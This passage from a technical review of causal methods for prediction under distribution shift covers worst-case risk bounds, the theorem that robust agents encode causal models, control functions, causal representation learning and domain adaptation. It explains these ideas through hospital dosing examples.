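2. Use Neural-TR to find an allowed environment where its risk is highest.
3. Generate data from that environment and add them to a collection.
4. Train a new predictor to minimise its largest risk over all the datasets in the collection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the worst environment that Neural-TR finds is hardly worse than those in the collection.

For discrete variables, the paper proves that the loop ends and that, with enough data, the final predictor's worst-case risk is close to the lowest possible. This proof assumes that step 2 finds the true worst case.

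### Experiments

The main experiment uses coloured images of handwritten digits. The task is to predict whether a digit is at least 5, but the labels are wrong about a quarter of the time. Colour agrees with the label in 90% of images in one training environment and 80% in the other. The selection diagram allows the relationship between colour and label to change in any way. Neural-TR estimated these worst-case error rates:

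| Predictor | Estimated worst-case error |
|---|---|
| ERM | 95% |
| Group distributionally robust optimisation | 90% |
| IRM | 65% |
| Random guessing | 50% |
| Classifier trained on greyscale images | 25% |
| CRO | 25% |

CRO began with a classifier that performed at chance. Neural-TR generated images in which nearly all digits labelled 5 or more were green, and the retrained classifier relied on colour. The next set of images reversed the colours. After training on both sets, the classifier used the digit's shape instead of its colour. Jalaldoust and colleagues point out that the comparison with other methods isn't fair, because only CRO received the selection diagram.

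In the example with ten causes, CRO chose to predict Y from Z alone. Another simulation modelled Alzheimer's disease in a hospital where blood pressure has a different mechanism. Predictors that used blood pressure did no better than chance in the worst case, while one that used only a symptom of the disease did better.

However, the reported worst cases for the smaller examples are too low. For the classifier that uses the ten causes and W, Neural-TR found a worst case of 90%, but the equations allow nearly 100%. For the CRO classifier that uses Z, the reported figure is 5% instead of nearly 10%. The gap is much larger in the drug example, where the paper reports 18% and the linear program allows about 96%.

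Neural-TR searches for a maximum, so if it stops too early, its result is lower than the true worst case and is not a guarantee. The linear program's answer is safer when the program is small enough to solve.

### When the graph is wrong

Even an exact calculation is valid only if the graph and its selection nodes are correct. If an analyst omitted the selection node on W, the classifier that uses W would appear to have a guaranteed error rate of 1% or 2%, but it would be wrong half the time in the new environment. By comparing the training environments, the analyst might find that W's mechanism differs between them, but couldn't learn which mechanisms will change in an unobserved hospital.

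Extra selection nodes do not invalidate the bound, because they only enlarge the set of environments it covers. But if every variable has a selection node, the diagram places no useful limit on the new environment.

Jalaldoust and colleagues acknowledge that the need for a graph restricts their method to a narrow class of problems. A graph is usually hard to draw for text or images. The coloured digits are an exception because the researchers created the colours themselves. The paper suggests developing methods that need only part of the graph.

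### Must a robust agent learn a causal model?

So far, the analyst has supplied causal knowledge and obtained a guarantee. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a result in the opposite direction. If an agent makes good decisions under a large enough family of shifts, one can reconstruct an approximate causal model from its decisions.

The paper's agent observes some variables and makes a decision, such as a prediction or a treatment. A utility function assigns a value to that decision in each state of the environment. Regret is again the shortfall from the best possible choice, here measured in expected utility. The agent knows which shift has occurred but can't retrain. In one example, a doctor moves to a ward where patients have received a certain treatment. The doctor knows this but has to make good decisions without experimenting on the patients.

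The theorem makes four main assumptions:

- **Shifts.** The agent has low regret under every local intervention on the environment's variables, including the hidden ones. A local intervention changes a variable using only its own value, for example by fixing it or adding a constant. The family also includes random mixtures of these interventions.
- **No feedback.** The decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its utility. This holds for most predictions but not for a robot that moves objects.
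- **Domain dependence.** No single policy is best for every distribution of the environment. Otherwise the agent could ignore the shifts.
- **Complete variables.** The model includes all common causes of its variables, although the agent need not observe them. The variables are discrete, and whoever reconstructs the model knows the utility function.

If the agent's regret is zero, its policies under all these shifts determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of all variables that directly or indirectly affect the utility. This holds for "almost all" environments, because the exceptions require exact numerical coincidences. For example, one variable may affect the variance of another but not its mean, when only that mean matters for the decision.

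If the regret is small but not zero, the errors in the reconstructed probabilities grow in proportion to it. The reconstructed graph contains no false arrows but may omit weak effects. Richens and Everitt also prove that an approximate causal model is enough for low regret.

### How decisions reveal causes

The proof involves finding the point at which a shift changes the agent's decision. Suppose a doctor can give a painkiller whose benefit depends on a hidden disease Y. Giving it has value +1 if the patient has Y and −1 otherwise, and withholding it has value 0. Another hidden condition, X, may cause Y.

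Imagine a ward where a treatment has removed X from every patient. If 20% of them have Y, the painkiller's average value is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so a perfect doctor withholds it. Now mix in patients to whom we have given Y, for whom its value is +1. If a fraction q comes from the first ward, the average value of the painkiller is

−0.6q + (1 − q)

This is zero at q = 0.625, where the doctor's decision changes. An observer who sees only the decisions can find this point by trying different mixtures, then work backwards to the average value of −0.6, and from that to the 20% rate of Y without X.

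The observer then repeats the procedure with patients who all have X. If 70% of them have Y, compared with 20% of patients without X, then X causes Y. The observer learns how common Y is in general from the doctor's decisions for patients whose X has not been changed. If 40% of these patients have Y, then 40% have X, because 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 70% = 40%. The observer has now reconstructed the whole model without measuring either disease. The general proof applies the same idea to one variable at a time, starting with the direct causes of the utility.

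Richens and Everitt tested a version of this method on 1,000 random environments with two hidden binary variables. When they allowed regret of up to 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions, the method still found the correct causal structure about 90% of the time.

The theorem also limits what training can achieve. To predict a label from some features with low regret after any known shift in either, an agent must have learned whether the features cause the label or the label causes the features. If its training data can't determine this, no algorithm can guarantee low regret for all these shifts.

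Transportability theory assumes that all the learner's knowledge takes the form of a causal graph, so it doesn't establish this limit on its own. A neural network might instead rely on other regularities, such as symmetries in images. Richens and Everitt make no assumption about how the agent arrived at its policies.

### Extensions and objections

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a similar theorem for agents whose actions change their environment. Instead of shifts, they consider many different goals in one environment, each requiring up to n steps in sequence. The agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. If P is the probability that an action leads from one state to another, its policy determines P with an error of at most

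√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.37 when n is 5 and 0.11 when n is 51. An agent that handles longer goals must therefore have a more accurate model. If an agent pursues only immediate outcomes, its policy may contain no information about these probabilities.

The theorem assumes a finite environment with fixed rules and a state the agent fully observes. The recovered model predicts how each action changes the whole state, but it doesn't always show which variables within the state affect one another.

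*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) credits Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) with extending the 2024 theorem to sequences of decisions that affect the environment. It also notes that the earlier theorems assume the agent is told which task or environment it faces, and that their proofs reconstruct the model by varying this input. An agent that has to work out its task or environment from experience has no such input to vary, so the information must be in its memory. The 2024 theorem still applies to agents that can do without the input, because they could ignore it if they were given it. But the observer must then let the agent gather experience under each shift.

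A more basic objection is that "learned" overstates the result. The proof shows that an observer could reconstruct a causal model from the agent's decisions under many different shifts, but not that the agent stores the model in a separate component or reasons with it. Richens and Everitt describe the policy as "informationally equivalent" to the model, which is a weaker claim than saying the agent learned it.

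### Why robust prediction doesn't always require the causal model

The theorem is compatible with the earlier result that data can determine a robust predictor without determining β*, because the earlier predictors cover a much smaller family of shifts than the theorem does.

If an agent can give the best linear predictor for any hospital that adds a known amount of random variation to its doses, we can learn from those predictors exactly the causal knowledge that dose shifts require. In the running example, the dose coefficient is 1.5 without added variation and 1.25 when the added variation has variance 1. From these two values, we can calculate that the dose's effect is 1 and its confounding covariance is 0.5. The temperature coefficient is always 1.5, so we can learn only the sum of temperature's effect and its confounding.

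If the agent also had to handle temperature shifts, this would no longer be enough. For added temperature variation with variance 1, the best temperature coefficient depends on the true effect:

| True effect of temperature | Confounding covariance | Best coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

If an agent always gave the right coefficient, we could infer the effect of temperature from its answers. But no agent can learn the right coefficient from the training data alone, because the data are consistent with all three rows. Richens and Everitt likewise expect that we can infer only part of the causal model from agents that are robust to fewer shifts.

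The classifier that uses Z is robust for a similar reason. The diagram rules out changes to Z's mechanism, so the classifier is robust without our knowing how the ten causes affect the outcome. The theorem's family includes changes to that mechanism. If an intervention swapped Z's 0s and 1s, this classifier would be wrong about 95% of the time.

Robust risk is also a less demanding standard than regret. The predictor (1, 1.5) protects against dose shifts of any size, but its risk in the reference hospital is 0.25 above the lowest possible, so a regret limit of 0.1 would rule it out.

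## Nonlinear effects and causal variables that must be learned

Unlike a binary treatment, a continuous dose allows infinitely many response curves, and the data show the curve only at the doses patients received. This problem was easy to miss in the linear model, because a line fitted at some doses gives a prediction at every other dose. The linear model also required measurements of the dose and the temperature, but datasets of images or text don't include measurements of such variables.

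### Curves that agree in training and diverge outside it

Suppose heart rate Y depends on the dose X through Y = f(X) + ξ, where f can be any continuous function. The training hospitals use doses from 0 to 4, and we assume we know that f(x) = x on this range. All three curves below are consistent with this.

| Dose | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect keeps rising | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Effect levels off after 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
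| Effect reverses after 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | −2 |

Other continuous curves pass through 1,000 or −1,000 at a dose of 10. Christiansen and colleagues prove more generally that if f may be any continuous function and new doses can fall outside the training range, then for every predictor, some model fits the training data and makes the predictor's worst-case risk exceed the best achievable one by as much as we like.

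Inside the training range, knowing f is enough for two kinds of interventions. The first removes the confounding, for example when doctors choose doses by lottery. The causal function f then has the lowest worst-case risk, even if only one of the possible new hospitals uses a lottery, because its risk is Var(ξ) everywhere and no predictor can do better where the dose contains no information about ξ. The second kind preserves the confounding, for example when doctors add a fixed amount to their usual dose. The best robust predictor then generally differs from f, but the training data still determine it.

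Under other interventions, we may have no guarantee even if we know f everywhere. In an example by Christiansen and colleagues, the new dose is proportional to the hidden confounder, whose scale we can't learn from the training data. So the new doses could be any size, and any linear predictor with the wrong causal coefficient could have an arbitrarily large error.

To predict outside the training range, we have to restrict f. The guarantee is exact if the values of f inside the range determine it everywhere. This is true of polynomials of a fixed degree, given enough distinct doses, and of smooth curves that continue as straight lines outside the range. In the table, the straight-line rule selects the first curve. But the rule is an assumption about the drug that we can't test with the training data.

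A limit on how steep f can be gives a weaker guarantee. Suppose the slope of f is always between −K and K, and the new doses are at most δ units outside the training range. If the new doses are unrelated to the confounder, Christiansen and colleagues show that any predictor with the same slope limit that equals f inside the training range has a worst-case risk at most 4K²δ² above the best achievable one. With K = 1 and a dose of 10, δ is 6 and the bound is 144, because two allowed curves can reach 10 and −2 at that dose, and the square of their difference is 12² = 144.

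A careful choice of predictor reduces this. Predicting 4 for every dose above 4 is wrong by at most 6 units at a dose of 10, which adds at most 36 to the risk. If doctors also know that more of the drug never lowers heart rate, f(10) is between 4 and 10. Predicting 7 is then wrong by at most 3 units, which adds at most 9 to the risk.

The same problem can arise in the effect of the environment on the covariates. Suppose doses depend on a hospital's altitude, and all the training hospitals are below 1,000 metres. If any continuous relationship between altitude and dose is possible, we can't bound the dose shift at 2,000 metres, so we can't choose a shift strength γ. Christiansen and colleagues prove that with hidden confounding, every predictor except the causal one may then have an arbitrarily large risk, even if f is linear.

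### Control functions

So far we have taken f as known inside the training range. With hidden confounding, we first have to separate f from the confounder's effect. Econometricians developed control functions for this purpose, and *Boosted Control Functions* (Gnecco, Peters and colleagues, 2023) adapts them to prediction under shift. The covariates are again X = A + η, where the shift A is a linear function of a recorded environment variable.

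1. Regress the covariates on the environment variable. The residual is η, the part that the environment does not explain.
2. Regress the outcome on the covariates and the residual together, as a sum f(X) + λ(η).

The control function λ(η) is the average of ξ given η. The method works because the environment is independent of η and ξ, so once we know η, the covariates contain no further information about ξ.

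In the first section, two patients at different hospitals had the same dose and temperature, but their expected heart rates were 3 and 2. Their dose residuals were 2 and 0. If λ is linear, each unit of residual must add 0.5 to heart rate, so λ accounts for 1 of the first patient's 3 units and the drug for the other 2. This doesn't require any assumption about the shape of the drug's effect.

This comparison requires some patients in both hospitals to receive the same dose. Gnecco and colleagues assume this overlap and a linear λ when the number of environments is finite. When the environment variable is continuous, f and λ can be any differentiable functions, as long as the combinations of environment and residual fill a convex region.

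Gnecco and colleagues also give an example without overlap. In hospital terms, suppose a drug has no effect, severity is uniform between −1 and 1, and heart rate is severity plus noise, which is also uniform between −1 and 1. One hospital sets the dose to severity minus 1 and the other to severity plus 1. The sign of the dose then identifies the hospital, so a predictor can recover severity exactly from the dose. Its risk is 1/3, while the correct function, which is zero everywhere, has risk 2/3. The predictor's errors also have the same distribution in both hospitals, so it would pass a test for invariance. But if a third hospital sets the dose to severity plus 3 and the predictor stays constant outside the training range, its risk rises to 5/3.

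When temperatures have never shifted, we can't tell how much of their association with heart rate belongs to f and how much to λ. The boosted control function avoids this problem by adding back whatever part of the confounding remains predictable:

f(x) + average of λ(η), given the covariates' components in the unseen directions

In the running example, this is X1 + X2 + 0.5·X2, or the predictor (1, 1.5) from the linear sections. Every way of dividing temperature's contribution between f and λ gives the same total. Gnecco and colleagues prove that the boosted control function has the lowest worst-case risk over shifts in the seen directions, if the shifts can be arbitrarily strong and the noise is, for example, Gaussian. The result also requires that the functions' values on the training data determine their values wherever new data may fall, so the limits on extrapolation still apply.

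In a simulation with ten covariates, the method was applied using random forests. Its error stayed nearly constant as the environment variables' standard deviation grew to ten times its training value, and was lower than that of the true causal function. An ordinary random forest did much worse under strong shifts. However, the simulation favoured the method because the true function was a decision tree, and decision trees and random forests both stay constant beyond the outermost training values. The simulation therefore doesn't show how well the method would predict an effect that keeps rising beyond that range.

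### Recovering variables from images

Now suppose each hospital stores only a photograph of the patient's infusion pump and thermometer. The dose and temperature are latent variables, which generate the data but were not recorded. We write the photograph as X = g(Z), where Z contains the latent variables and the mixing function g maps them to pixels. Causal representation learning tries to recover Z, and sometimes the causal relationships within it, from X.

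The best possible result here is identification up to permutation and scaling. One learned variable is then the dose and another is the temperature, each in an unknown unit and possibly with its sign reversed, but we don't know which is which. Identification up to an affine map is weaker because the learned variables may be mixtures, such as dose plus temperature and dose minus temperature, with constants added.

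A single environment is generally not enough for either. If dose and temperature are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1, we can rotate the pair by any angle without changing its distribution. The rotated variables, with the mixing function changed to match, explain the photographs equally well.

A second environment helps if the mixing function stays the same. Suppose the second hospital again adds two units to every dose. For any photograph, the logarithm of its probability density in the second hospital divided by its density in the reference hospital is

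2 · dose − 2

The mixing function changes both densities by the same factor, which cancels in their ratio. If we train a flexible classifier to tell which hospital a photograph came from, we can therefore recover the dose from its log-odds, up to a scale and a constant. We can recover the temperature in the same way using a hospital that shifts temperatures.

Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing*, prove a much more general version. They assume that

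- the mixing function is differentiable and different latent values always produce different data
- the latent variables follow a linear, acyclic structural causal model with independent Gaussian noise, so none of them share a hidden confounder
- each new environment changes the equation of exactly one latent variable, and every latent variable changes in at least one environment
- the analyst knows which environment is the reference, but not which variable changed in the others

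If every intervention is also "perfect", meaning that it cuts the variable off from its causes, the latent variables are identifiable up to permutation and scaling, and so is their causal graph. With d latent variables, this takes d interventions and a reference environment. Fewer interventions are not enough in general, even if the mixing function is linear.

The additive shifts in the earlier sections are less informative when the shifted variable has causes of its own, because those causes still influence it. The latent variables are still identifiable up to a linear map, but Buchholz and colleagues show that any causal graph can fit the data if all the interventions are such shifts. In the photograph example, shifts are enough because neither variable causes the other.

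Their algorithm trains a neural network to distinguish each intervention's data from the reference data. On simulated data with five latent variables and 100 observed features, the average correlation between the true and learned variables was 0.99, compared with 0.59 for a standard variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct data. On computer-generated images of two, five and ten balls, where the latent variables were the balls' coordinates, the correlations were 0.87, 0.94 and 0.89, compared with at most 0.31 for the autoencoder.

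Identifiability doesn't guarantee that training will succeed. In a test with no mean shifts, the neural network's correlation was only 0.05, although the theorem still applied. Buchholz and colleagues explain that without mean shifts, the optimisation often fails to find the best solution.

Requiring each intervention to change only one variable is also restrictive. *Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions* (2023) allows interventions on several variables at once, but only with a linear mixing function.

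### The 2026 two-environment result

Montagna and Locatello (2026) prove in *Causal learning with the invariance principle* that a base environment and two auxiliary ones are enough to identify the causal graph, even when the effects are nonlinear. The number of environments therefore doesn't always have to grow with the number of variables.

This doesn't contradict the requirement of d interventions, because the two results concern different problems. The observed variables in the new result are already the causal variables, such as dose and heart rate, and the latent variables are their noise terms. The theorem therefore doesn't show how to recover a dose from a photograph. Its main assumptions are:

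- The causal graph is acyclic, and there are no hidden confounders.
- The function that turns the noise terms into the observed variables is smooth, has a smooth inverse, and is the same in every environment.
- Every noise term's distribution changes between environments, and the two auxiliary environments do not change things in the same way.
- The variables have no independences except those that the graph implies.

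Suppose the dose affects heart rate. For each auxiliary environment, we take the difference in log density from the base environment, as in the photograph example, and differentiate it with respect to heart rate. This gives a product of two factors. One describes how the noise term in heart rate varies with heart rate. It is unknown but the same for both auxiliary environments, so dividing one environment's result by the other's removes it.

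The ratio for heart rate depends only on the noise in heart rate, which is independent of the dose. The corresponding ratio for the dose depends on both noise terms, so it isn't independent of heart rate. This difference reveals the direction of the effect. With more variables, Montagna and Locatello look for one whose ratio is independent of all the other variables. That variable causes none of the others, so they place it last in the causal order, remove it, and repeat.

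They also prove that the causal functions are identifiable, apart from an arbitrary rescaling of each noise term. One could then answer counterfactual questions, such as what a particular patient's heart rate would have been on a lower dose.

The assumption of no hidden confounding excludes the running example. The earlier method backShift also needs three environments in total and tolerates constant hidden confounding, but it requires linear effects. Requiring every noise term to change is also demanding, because it leaves no unseen directions. Montagna and Locatello show that analysts can detect some violations from the data, but leave open which parts of the graph would remain identifiable.

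Their simulations used three environments with 3,000 observations each. The estimated order ruled out about 10% of the true causal arrows with three variables and 30% with 20, while methods that use only one environment did no better than a random order. They describe the algorithm as more a check on the theory than a practical tool.

### Predicting interventions outside the training range

Saengkyongam, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation*, address both difficulties together. They want to predict a nonlinear effect outside the training range when the causal variables are latent. Their model is

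Z = MA + V

X = g(Z)

Y = ℓ(Z) + U

Here A is a recorded action, such as a pump setting, and M is an unknown matrix. The noise terms V and U are independent of A but may be correlated with each other, which allows hidden confounding. The goal is to predict the average outcome for a value of A that never occurred in training.

Regressing Y on A can't do this, for the same reason that the three curves above all fit. But the latent variables Z also vary because of V. If V can take any value, the training distribution already includes every value of Z, and with unlimited data we can learn ℓ everywhere. Because A affects Z linearly, we also know how far a new action moves Z. The method therefore makes an assumption about how actions affect the latent variables instead of one about the shape of the outcome function.

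The procedure has four steps:

1. Train an autoencoder that turns each observation X into a few numbers φ(X). Penalise it if the average of φ(X) is not a linear function of A.
2. Regress φ(X) on A and keep the residuals.
3. Regress Y on φ(X) and the residuals, as a sum of two functions. This is the control-function step, and it removes the confounding.
4. For a new action, use the regression from step 2 to predict the average φ(X), and add each training residual to it. Apply the first function from step 3 to each result and average, correcting for an additive constant.

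Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that if the average of φ(X) is linear in A and φ loses no information, then φ(X) equals Z up to an affine map. They assume at least as many action variables as latent variables, a smooth mixing function and a suitable noise distribution, such as a Gaussian. The actions must also vary continuously over some region, so a few hospital labels would not be enough.

Learning Z up to an affine map is sufficient because later steps undo the map. Suppose Z = A + V, where V is standard normal, and the average outcome given Z is Z² without confounding. At A = 3, the correct answer is the average of (3 + V)², which is 10. If the autoencoder learns φ(X) = 2Z + 5 instead of Z, step 2 gives 2A + 5 with residual 2V. Step 3 then learns the function ((φ − 5)/2)², so step 4 still averages (3 + V)² and gives 10.

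The requirement that V can take any value is harder to satisfy with limited data. If A was uniform between −1 and 1 in this example's training data, only about 0.4% of observations had Z above 3, whereas half would have Z above 3 at A = 3. The prediction at A = 3 would then depend heavily on a few unusual training observations.

All the experiments in the paper use simulated data. The first tested the autoencoder with 1,000 observations, ten observed features, and two or four latent variables. As A's effect on Z became stronger, a linear regression on the learned variables came to explain nearly all the variation in the true ones. Two standard autoencoders without the penalty did much worse.

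The next experiment tested predictions with 10,000 observations and the nonlinear function ℓ(z) = −2z + 10 sin(z). The actions ranged over ±0.2, ±0.7 or ±1.2 in training. Predictions for actions outside the training range improved as that range widened and were almost perfect at ±1.2, while a neural network that predicted Y from A alone failed. In a test with two, four or ten latent variables, each action varied from −1 to 1 in training and from −3 to −1 in testing. The method again had a much lower error than the neural network, and about the same error as a version that received the true latent variables. But the simulated actions affected the latent variables linearly, so these results don't show how much less accurate the method would be if the effects were nonlinear.

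Later papers extend the theory to cell biology, where a perturbation might be a drug or a change to a gene. *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption* (2025) proves guarantees for unseen perturbations that add shifts to latent variables, and its tests include synthetic data. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) divides the latent variables into two groups and proves that one is identifiable up to permutation and scaling, and the other up to a linear map.

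*Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025) tests these methods on a physical system rather than in simulation. In cells, the true latent variables are generally unknown, so researchers can't compare the learned variables with them as they can in a simulation. They can still test whether the learned variables help predict the effects of new perturbations.

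## Which extra data resolve what training leaves open

Suppose again that the training hospitals differ only in their doses. From their data, we can learn that temperature's effect and its confounding covariance add up to 1.5, but not how much each contributes. In a new hospital, unreliable heating adds random variation with variance 3 to temperatures. The best temperature coefficient there is β*₂ + (1.5 − β*₂)/4, which is 0.38 if temperature has no effect, 1.13 if the effect is 1, and 1.5 if the effect is 1.5. We need more data to tell which is right, and different kinds of data settle different parts of the problem.

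| Extra data | What they determine | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Covariates and heart rates from another hospital that shifts temperatures | The effect of temperature | How much temperatures shift in the new hospital |
| Covariates from the new hospital | How much temperatures shift there | The effect of temperature |
| Covariates and heart rates from the new hospital | The best predictor there | Little with many patients, a lot with few |

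Heart rates from the new hospital are the most direct evidence, but they are often scarce, as in the intensive-care study.

### Choosing the next environment

In the linear model, we learn more about β* from a new environment if its shift has a component in an unseen direction, even if it also has components in directions we have already seen. If a hospital raises both dose and temperature by one unit, average heart rate rises by 2. We already know that the dose accounts for 1, so the effect of temperature must be 1.

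The reduction in worst-case robust risk measures how much an experiment helps. The analyst who allowed temperature effects between −2 and 2 could guarantee a risk of at most 6.75 under temperature shifts with second moment 1. An experiment on temperature would lower that bound to 0.625, but running another experiment on doses instead would leave it at 6.75.

Gamella and Heinze-Deml (2020), in *Active Invariant Causal Prediction*, choose experiments to find the direct causes of an outcome when there is no hidden confounding. If an experiment changes a direct cause, every invariant set must contain that cause, apart from numerical coincidences, because no other covariate can block the direct route from it to the outcome. One experiment on each direct cause is therefore enough for invariant causal prediction to find all of them.

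Since we don't know the direct causes in advance, Gamella and Heinze-Deml propose three rules for narrowing down the choice:

- Experiment only on covariates that have a nonzero coefficient when we regress the outcome on all of them. These include the direct causes, but also effects such as the alarms.
- If an experiment leaves the outcome's distribution unchanged, don't experiment on that covariate again, because it is neither a direct nor an indirect cause.
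- Skip any covariate that currently appears in fewer than half of the accepted sets. Adding a direct cause to an invariant set always gives another invariant set, so direct causes appear in at least half of them.

For example, changing the monitor settings doesn't change heart rates, so the second rule eliminates the alarms. With data from the same experiment, the invariance test also rejects every set that contains the alarms or anything they trigger, such as nurses' visits. The third rule then skips nurses' visits, although nobody has experimented on them.

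If an analyst plans T experiments and runs each round of tests at level α/T, the probability that she reports any false cause is at most α. This holds whichever rule she uses to choose the experiments, although a poor choice wastes money.

In simulations with 300 random linear models of 12 variables, the second rule worked well with 10, 100 or 1,000 observations per experiment. The first rule found causes quickly but often stopped making progress because the lasso regression that selected the covariates had missed a cause. Random choice was slower but the most reliable when the number of experiments was unlimited. Gamella and Heinze-Deml also compared active invariant causal prediction with ABCD, a Bayesian method from 2019. ABCD was more accurate in the first few experiments but returned more false causes. Active invariant causal prediction often returned no causes at first, then came close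 to the full set over 50 experiments.

*Causal Discovery and Prediction* (2023) observes that most research on causal discovery with interventions assumes there are no hidden confounders. *Sequential Underspecified Instrument Selection for Cause-Effect Estimation* (2023) allows them. In its setting, the experimenter can't set the treatments directly but can randomise a few instruments at a time from a larger pool. The algorithm weighs the expected information from each group of instruments against its cost, and tracks which components of the causal effect the data identify. It stops when the data identify the whole effect, and until then it gives an upper bound on the error in the remaining components. This suits the linear model well, because an experiment's value there depends on which directions earlier experiments have covered. However, the user has to specify how similar the instruments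 are.

### Covariates from the new environment

In the hospital with unreliable heating, temperature has a second moment of 4, compared with 1 in the reference hospital, so the shift has a second moment of 3. Kostin and colleagues note that an analyst with covariates from the new environment can compute the bound M on the shifts directly. They use the full second-moment matrix as the bound, but subtracting the reference hospital's matrix gives the shift itself, and so a less cautious predictor. Either way, the analyst no longer has to guess γ and γ′, but the best predictor still depends on β* and the confounding covariance. The calculation also assumes that the hidden variables haven't shifted, which the analyst can't confirm from the covariates alone.

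If the training hospitals shifted every direction that the new one does, its covariates are all we need. Shen and colleagues use them in DRIG-A, a version of DRIG that adapts to the new environment. Let Gₑ be the second-moment matrix of the covariates and outcome together in environment e. DRIG finds the best predictor for the matrix

G₀ + Σₑ wₑ(Gₑ − G₀)

where wₑ = γωₑ. DRIG-A chooses the weights wₑ, none of them negative, that bring this matrix as close as possible to the one estimated in the new environment. The entries for the covariates count in proportion to the number of unlabelled patients (those whose outcome is unknown), and the entries that involve the outcome count in proportion to the number of labelled ones. The method therefore also works with no labels.

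Suppose the training data come from the reference hospital, one that adds two units to every dose, and one that adds variance 3 to temperatures. In a new hospital, dose has a second moment of 3 and temperature has one of 7. These are 2 and 6 above the reference values, compared with shifts of 4 and 3 in training, so the DRIG-A weights are 0.5 and 2. The resulting predictor, (1.17, 1.07), is the best one for the new hospital, and finding it requires no heart-rate data from there.

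If no training hospital had shifted temperatures, DRIG-A would keep the temperature coefficient at 1.5, as DRIG does, even with thousands of heart rates from the new hospital.

### Adding a few labels with DRIG-A+

DRIG-A+ can reshape the training shifts as well as reweight them. In the penalty term, it multiplies the covariates by a matrix Γₓ and the outcome by a number γ_y. The unlabelled patients determine Γₓ, so only γ_y requires labelled ones. Because of this flexibility, DRIG-A+ generally doesn't recover β* as its protection grows, even when β* is identifiable.

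Shen and colleagues compare DRIG-A+ with OLS fitted only to the labelled patients from the new environment, using all the covariates. They prove that DRIG-A+ has a lower expected risk if there are enough unlabelled patients and few enough labelled ones. The theorem requires that there is more than one covariate and that the products of covariates and outcome vary more between patients than their averages differ between the reference environment and the new one. It doesn't give the size of the advantage or the maximum number of labelled patients, which could be as low as one.

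In the running example, suppose the average training shift has second moment 1 for doses and 0.01 for temperatures, while both are 1 in the new hospital. To match the new covariates exactly, Γₓ has to scale temperature shifts by 10 and leave dose shifts unchanged. The outcome would need the same two factors, but γ_y is a single number. Even with unlimited labels, DRIG-A+ gives coefficients of about (1.29, 0.80), while the best coefficients for that hospital are (1.25, 1.25). Its risk is 0.40 above the lowest possible.

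If all variables are normally distributed, OLS on n labelled patients has an expected risk about 20/n above the lowest possible. For DRIG-A+, the excess is about 0.40 + 11/n, because it still has to estimate γ_y. DRIG-A+ therefore does better with up to 23 labelled patients and worse with more. DRIG-A uses no labels and gives about (1.25, 1.50), with a risk 0.12 above the lowest possible. In this case, DRIG-A+'s extra flexibility makes predictions worse.

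In a test on gene activity, Shen and colleagues pooled the 50 test environments where reference OLS had done worst and gave the adaptive methods, DRIG-A and DRIG-A+, a small labelled sample from the pool. Both predicted better than every method that used only training data, and DRIG-A+ did better than DRIG-A. DRIG-A+ was also more accurate and more stable than OLS on the new data, though the margin shrank as the number of labels grew. Since the test used only environments with poor OLS results, it gives little evidence about typical ones.

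### Using labels to choose among candidate predictors

*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, from June 2026, uses labels to choose among several predictors rather than to tune one. The analyst lists the covariate sets that might be invariant, fits a linear predictor to the training data for each set, and compares the predictors on labelled patients from the new environment. The list can come from a causal graph or from invariance tests. If it comes from tests, it includes every accepted set, not just the covariates common to all of them.

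The paper's example has four covariates and no hidden confounding. In hospital terms, dose and temperature each raise heart rate by one unit. The alarm measure and a wristband reading each equal heart rate plus an error. All the noise terms have variance 1. The new hospital adds t units to dose, temperature and the alarm measure, but its wristbands work as before. The candidates then have these risks:

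| Covariates used | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 3 | t = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.33 | 0.44 | 1.33 | 4.33 |
| Dose, temperature, wristband | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Dose, temperature | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Dose | 2.00 | 3.00 | 11.00 | 38.00 |

If the training hospitals differ only in their doses, all eight covariate sets that contain dose pass the invariance test. Invariant causal prediction correctly reports dose as a cause, but a predictor that uses only dose does worst of the four. IRM, risk extrapolation and group distributionally robust optimisation all select the predictor that uses all four covariates. The best set for large shifts is among the eight accepted sets, but the training data can't show which one it is.

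The paper's procedure for choosing has three steps:

1. Fit a regression to half of the labelled patients. Discard every candidate whose predictions differ from the regression's by more than the regression's own likely error. If no candidate is left, use the regression.
2. On the other half, combine the remaining candidates into a weighted average that favours the more accurate ones. Discard those whose predictions are too far from the average.
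3. Repeat step 2 until it discards no more candidates, and use the average. If it discards all of them, use the one that was closest to the average.

The first step protects against negative transfer, which means doing worse than if we had ignored the training data.

### How many labels are enough

Let n be the number of labelled patients and d the number of covariates. A candidate's excess risk is its risk minus the lowest risk of any linear predictor in the new environment. With unlimited training data, the paper proves that the procedure's excess risk is, with high probability, at most the smaller of

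- a constant times d/n, the usual error of a regression on the labelled patients alone
- the excess risk of the best candidate, plus the largest gap in risk that n labels are too few to detect

If the best candidate's excess risk is small, the procedure can detect gaps between candidates larger than a constant times log(K)/n, where K is the number of candidates left after the first step and n is the number of labelled patients. Picking the candidate with the lowest average error on those patients can require gaps of order √(log(K)/n). To detect a gap of 0.01 between two candidates, the procedure needs on the order of 100 labels, compared with 10,000 for the simpler method.

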